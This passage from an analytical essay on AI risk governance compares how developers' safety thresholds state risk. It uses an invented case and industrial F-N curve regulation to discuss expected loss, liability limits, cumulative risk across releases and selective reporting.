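AI companies state risk in different forms, so their rules can classify the same model differently. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", with OpenAI's High threshold, which describes what a model can do. A model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. The researchers propose converting both thresholds into expected yearly harm and multiplying by a factor for how the company releases the model. The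 factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers and lower for restricted access. It can be above 1 for open weights, which anyone can download, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

This makes the rules comparable, but one multiplier can't show whether a release makes attacks more frequent or more damaging. Suppose an open release doubled the expected loss in the invented case to $210 million. The chance of any harm would rise from 5.1% to 10.2% if both harms became twice as likely, but it would stay at 5.1% if each caused twice as much damage.

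An open release would defeat Measures A and B, because identity checks and account monitoring require the developer to control access. Only the backup payment system would still help. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a release adds little risk if people can already get similar abilities elsewhere, but notes that a comparison at the time of release doesn't settle how much harm the model could cause later.

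Vague wording lets the company choose how to state risk. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to safety frameworks, reports that one developer replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models at its high-risk threshold. The new rule allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to that of a "moderate" model. Measure C might do that if the developer judges risk by expected loss, but not if it judges risk by the chance of a billion-dollar disaster.

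### Prevention or damage limitation?

Measures A and B are meant to prevent harm, while Measure C limits the damage. An organization that tracks only the probability of an incident will see no benefit from C and may spend its whole budget on prevention. Flood planners are less likely to make this mistake. TU Delft notes that the number of deaths in a flood depends on warnings and evacuation as well as on whether the dike breaks.

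The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends a similar mix for AI, which it calls defence in depth. It compares this to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing against an infectious disease, since none is fully effective alone. Paté-Cornell argues that planners should also prepare their response to rare losses, and that anyone who decides to ignore a rare but grave event should do so explicitly.

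Expected loss is a better guide to dividing a budget than probability alone, but planners can't simply add up the savings from each measure. Measures B and C would separately save $50 million and $90 million, which together is more than the entire expected loss of $105 million. They overlap because both reduce the harm from the same attack:

| Measures in place | Expected loss | Saving compared with no measure |
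|---|---|---|
| B only | $55 million | $50 million |
| C only | $15 million | $90 million |
| B and C | $10 million | $95 million |

With the backup system in place, monitoring saves only another $5 million a year. A planner who ranked the measures once and bought the top two might pay ten times too much for monitoring.

The case also assumes that the backup works. If it fails, the attack costs the full $100 billion, so C saves more than B only if the backup has at least a 56% chance of working (50 ÷ 90). That may be hard to establish for a system that nobody has used in a real emergency.

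Some harms have no equivalent of Measure C. Momal writes in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* that an early approach to nuclear safety, which gave extra weight to large accidents, suits cases where people can reduce an accident's probability but not its severity. Human extinction is the clearest example in AI, and a single probability leaves out little of the information needed to compare ways to prevent it. But banks and companies can limit the damage from fraud and cyberattacks after prevention fails, as people can with floods.

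### Insurance and liability limits

A severity floor ignores losses below it, while a limit on what a company has to pay ignores the part of a loss above it. The limit might come from a law, an insurance policy or the company's own wealth, since a bankrupt company can't pay its victims in full. In the invented case, the limit changes which safety measure saves the company the most money:

| Most the company has to pay | Expected payment a year | Saved by Measure A | Saved by Measure B | Saved by Measure C |
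|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $6 million | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | 0 |
| $10 billion | $15 million | $2.5 million | $5 million | 0 |
| $100 billion | $105 million | $2.5 million | $50 million | $90 million |

With a $1 billion limit, the company does best with Measure A, which prevents the least harm. Measure C saves it nothing, because an attack costs it $1 billion whether the total damage is $10 billion or $100 billion. An insurer with the same limit on its policy would also prefer Measure A, and might offer a discount for identity checks but not for the backup system.

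A $10 billion limit and Measure C both reduce the company's expected payment to $15 million. But Measure C prevents the other $90 million of expected loss, while the limit leaves victims or the government to bear that loss. A lawmaker who saw only the company's expected payment could not tell the two apart.

Removing the limit would not solve the problem if nobody could pay. An insurer that charged the expected loss of $105 million a year would need about 950 years of premiums to cover one attack. A rule about reserves might not account for the attack at all. If the law required a company to hold enough money to cover its losses in 99 years out of 100, $100 million would be enough, because the chance of a larger loss is only 0.1%. A lawmaker therefore needs at least the upper part of the exceedance curve to set a limit. Lawmakers may also have to require measures like C directly, since companies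 with limited liability have little reason to pay for them.

### Approving one release after another

A limit that looks strict for one model can allow a large total risk. Suppose regulators approve any model with at most a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss. If companies release 100 models that each just meet the limit, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such loss is:

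1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

To keep the total probability of harm at 1%, the regulators would have to limit each model's probability to about 1 in 10,000. Expected loss makes the growth in risk easier to see, because 100 models with an expected loss of $100 million each have a total expected loss of $10 billion.

The risks of different models are probably not independent, since companies use similar methods and defend against the same attackers. If a shared flaw made all 100 models fail together or not at all, the chance of a disaster would stay at 0.1%, but the damage could be much greater than $100 billion.

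Total risk can also grow with the number of users. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the example of a car with a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing somebody through a technical fault. If 1,000 people own one, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year, but if 10 million do, it is 100. The risk per car is the same in both cases, so a limit on that risk would not distinguish between them. A limit on an AI model's risk per user or per conversation would have the same weakness.

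Another problem arises when companies compare each release only with the one before. If every new model may be 10% riskier than its predecessor, the risk after 20 releases can be 6.7 times the original (1.1²⁰). Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) describes the same problem for a model's performance, where small permitted declines can add up to a large one. Two of its remedies would also work for risk: comparing every release with one fixed model, or capping the total increase across releases.

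### Limits on the whole curve

Regulators of chemical plants and dams have long had a way to judge more than one point on the curve. They plot F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N, the number of deaths. This F–N curve is an exceedance curve for deaths. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the plant's curve should stay below it. TU Delft gives the general formula for the line:

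F(n) ≤ C / n^α

C is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents with at least one death, and α sets how steeply the limit falls as the number of deaths rises. If α is 1, accidents with 10 times as many deaths must be 10 times rarer, so each death counts the same whether an accident kills one person or a thousand. If α is 2, they must be 100 times rarer, which reflects an extra aversion to large accidents.

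The Dutch limit for industrial sites used a C of 1 in 1,000 and an α of 2. Britain set a single point in 2001. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's later guidance for chemical sites drew a line with an α of 1 through that point. The two lines give these limits:

| Deaths in one accident, at least | Britain (α = 1) | Netherlands (α = 2) |
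|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The Dutch limit is 100 times as strict as the British one at 10 deaths and 10,000 times as strict at 1,000. The legal effect also differed, because Dutch authorities could approve a site above the limit if they gave reasons.

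The slope determines whether the three imaginary AI systems, which each cause 10 expected deaths a year, exceed the limit by the same factor. All three are at 1,000 times the British limit, if the first system's 10 yearly deaths count as one accident. The system that kills 10 people every year is at 100,000 times the Dutch limit, the one with a 1% chance of killing 1,000 is at 10 million times, and the one with a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million is at 100 billion times.

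Regulators could draw a similar line for money. If the yearly chance of losing x dollars or more must not exceed $50 million / x, then the limit is 0.5% for $10 billion and 0.05% for $100 billion. The model with the three possible safety measures fails this test with no measure or with Measure A. It passes narrowly with B and easily with C, so in this case the line ranks the measures in the same order as expected loss.

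An AI regulator could not simply adopt the industrial figures. HSE based its criterion on a group of industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, whose risk British ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE warned that the criterion might not be valid even for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) summarizes two objections to the method itself that Evans and Verlander published in 1997. The first is that the method considers only the point where a system's curve comes closest to the limit, or exceeds it by the most. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* illustrates this with two systems that both just meet the same limit. In one, every accident kills the same number of people, and the expected number of deaths is 0.01 a year. The other system's curve touches the line at every number of deaths, and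 its expected number of deaths is 0.075 a year, 7.5 times as many.

The second and more serious objection is that the lines give inconsistent answers. Suppose each plant is allowed at most 1/n accidents a year that kill n or more people. One plant has 0.1 accidents a year that kill 10 people, and another has 0.01 a year that kill 100, so both just meet the limit. Together, they should just meet a combined limit of 2/n. But they have 0.11 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, which is only 55% of the 0.2 allowed. If the regulator instead treated them as one plant with a limit of 1/n, they would fail, because 0.11 is more than 0.1. An AI company could face the same problem if the result depended on whether it counted two products as one system.

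Evans and Verlander preferred to minimize the average harm, with extra weight for large accidents if society wants it. The weight then has to be explicit, which also shows how extreme the weight implied by a steep line is. Høj starts from a value of 7 million Swiss francs for preventing one death. With a slope α of 2, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as 7 trillion francs, or 7 billion per death. With an α of 3, the same accident counts as 7,000 trillion francs, more than 70 times the yearly output of the world economy. Høj recommends estimating the indirect effects of large accidents, such as damage to the wider economy, instead of using the slope as a substitute.

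HSE made a similar shift in its guidance for chemical sites. It said that researchers had questioned using a formula to give large accidents extra weight, and it told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths. That rule also involves a value judgement, that 1,000 deaths in one accident are no worse than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents.

### What a full distribution distorts

A full distribution takes time to produce, and the delay can lead to greater losses than the errors in a rough estimate would. HSE called a complete risk analysis the best available method for accidents with many deaths, but found that chemical companies were reluctant to do one because it needed so much time and expertise. HSE gave its inspectors quick approximations instead. In the invented case, a developer that spent a year refining the curve before choosing Measure C would accept an extra $90 million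 of expected loss. The delay would be worthwhile only if the analysis had a good chance of changing the decision.

*Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a note for Dutch local authorities from Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, reports that the F–N curve did not match how officials and citizens thought about risk. Under a new planning law, in force since 2024, the government replaced the curve with "attention areas", zones around hazardous sites where a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could kill people indoors. The boundary depends mainly on how far the effects reach, although planners leave out accidents below a very low probability. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) adds that authorities must still consider the chance of 10 or more deaths, but no longer have to draw the curve. A zone on a map is easier to use than the curve when deciding where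 to build a school, but it doesn't show whether an accident there is likely or extremely rare.

A curve can include only harms expressed on its scale, so a measure that prevented wrongful refusals of benefits might show no benefit on a curve of financial losses. Ziosi and colleagues similarly criticise cost-benefit analysis for dealing poorly with harms that are hard to quantify. Even deaths can be hard to add up. HSE noted that there were no agreed weights for comparing the death of a child with that of an older person, or for irreversible effects on future generations.

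A curve of total losses also doesn't show who bears them. Ten expected deaths a year could be spread across a country or fall on one small town. Dutch rules therefore limit the risk at each location too, so that nobody living near a new industrial site should face more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying from an accident there.

Finally, someone who has the whole curve can choose which part to mention. A developer that adopted Measure A could say it had almost halved the chance of harm. With Measure B it could say it had halved the chance of a catastrophe, and with Measure C that it had cut expected losses by 86%. All three statements would be true, but none would show that another measure did better on a different test. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the loss levels and the time period before developers submit their figures, and by requiring every developer to report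 both the probability for each level and the expected loss.
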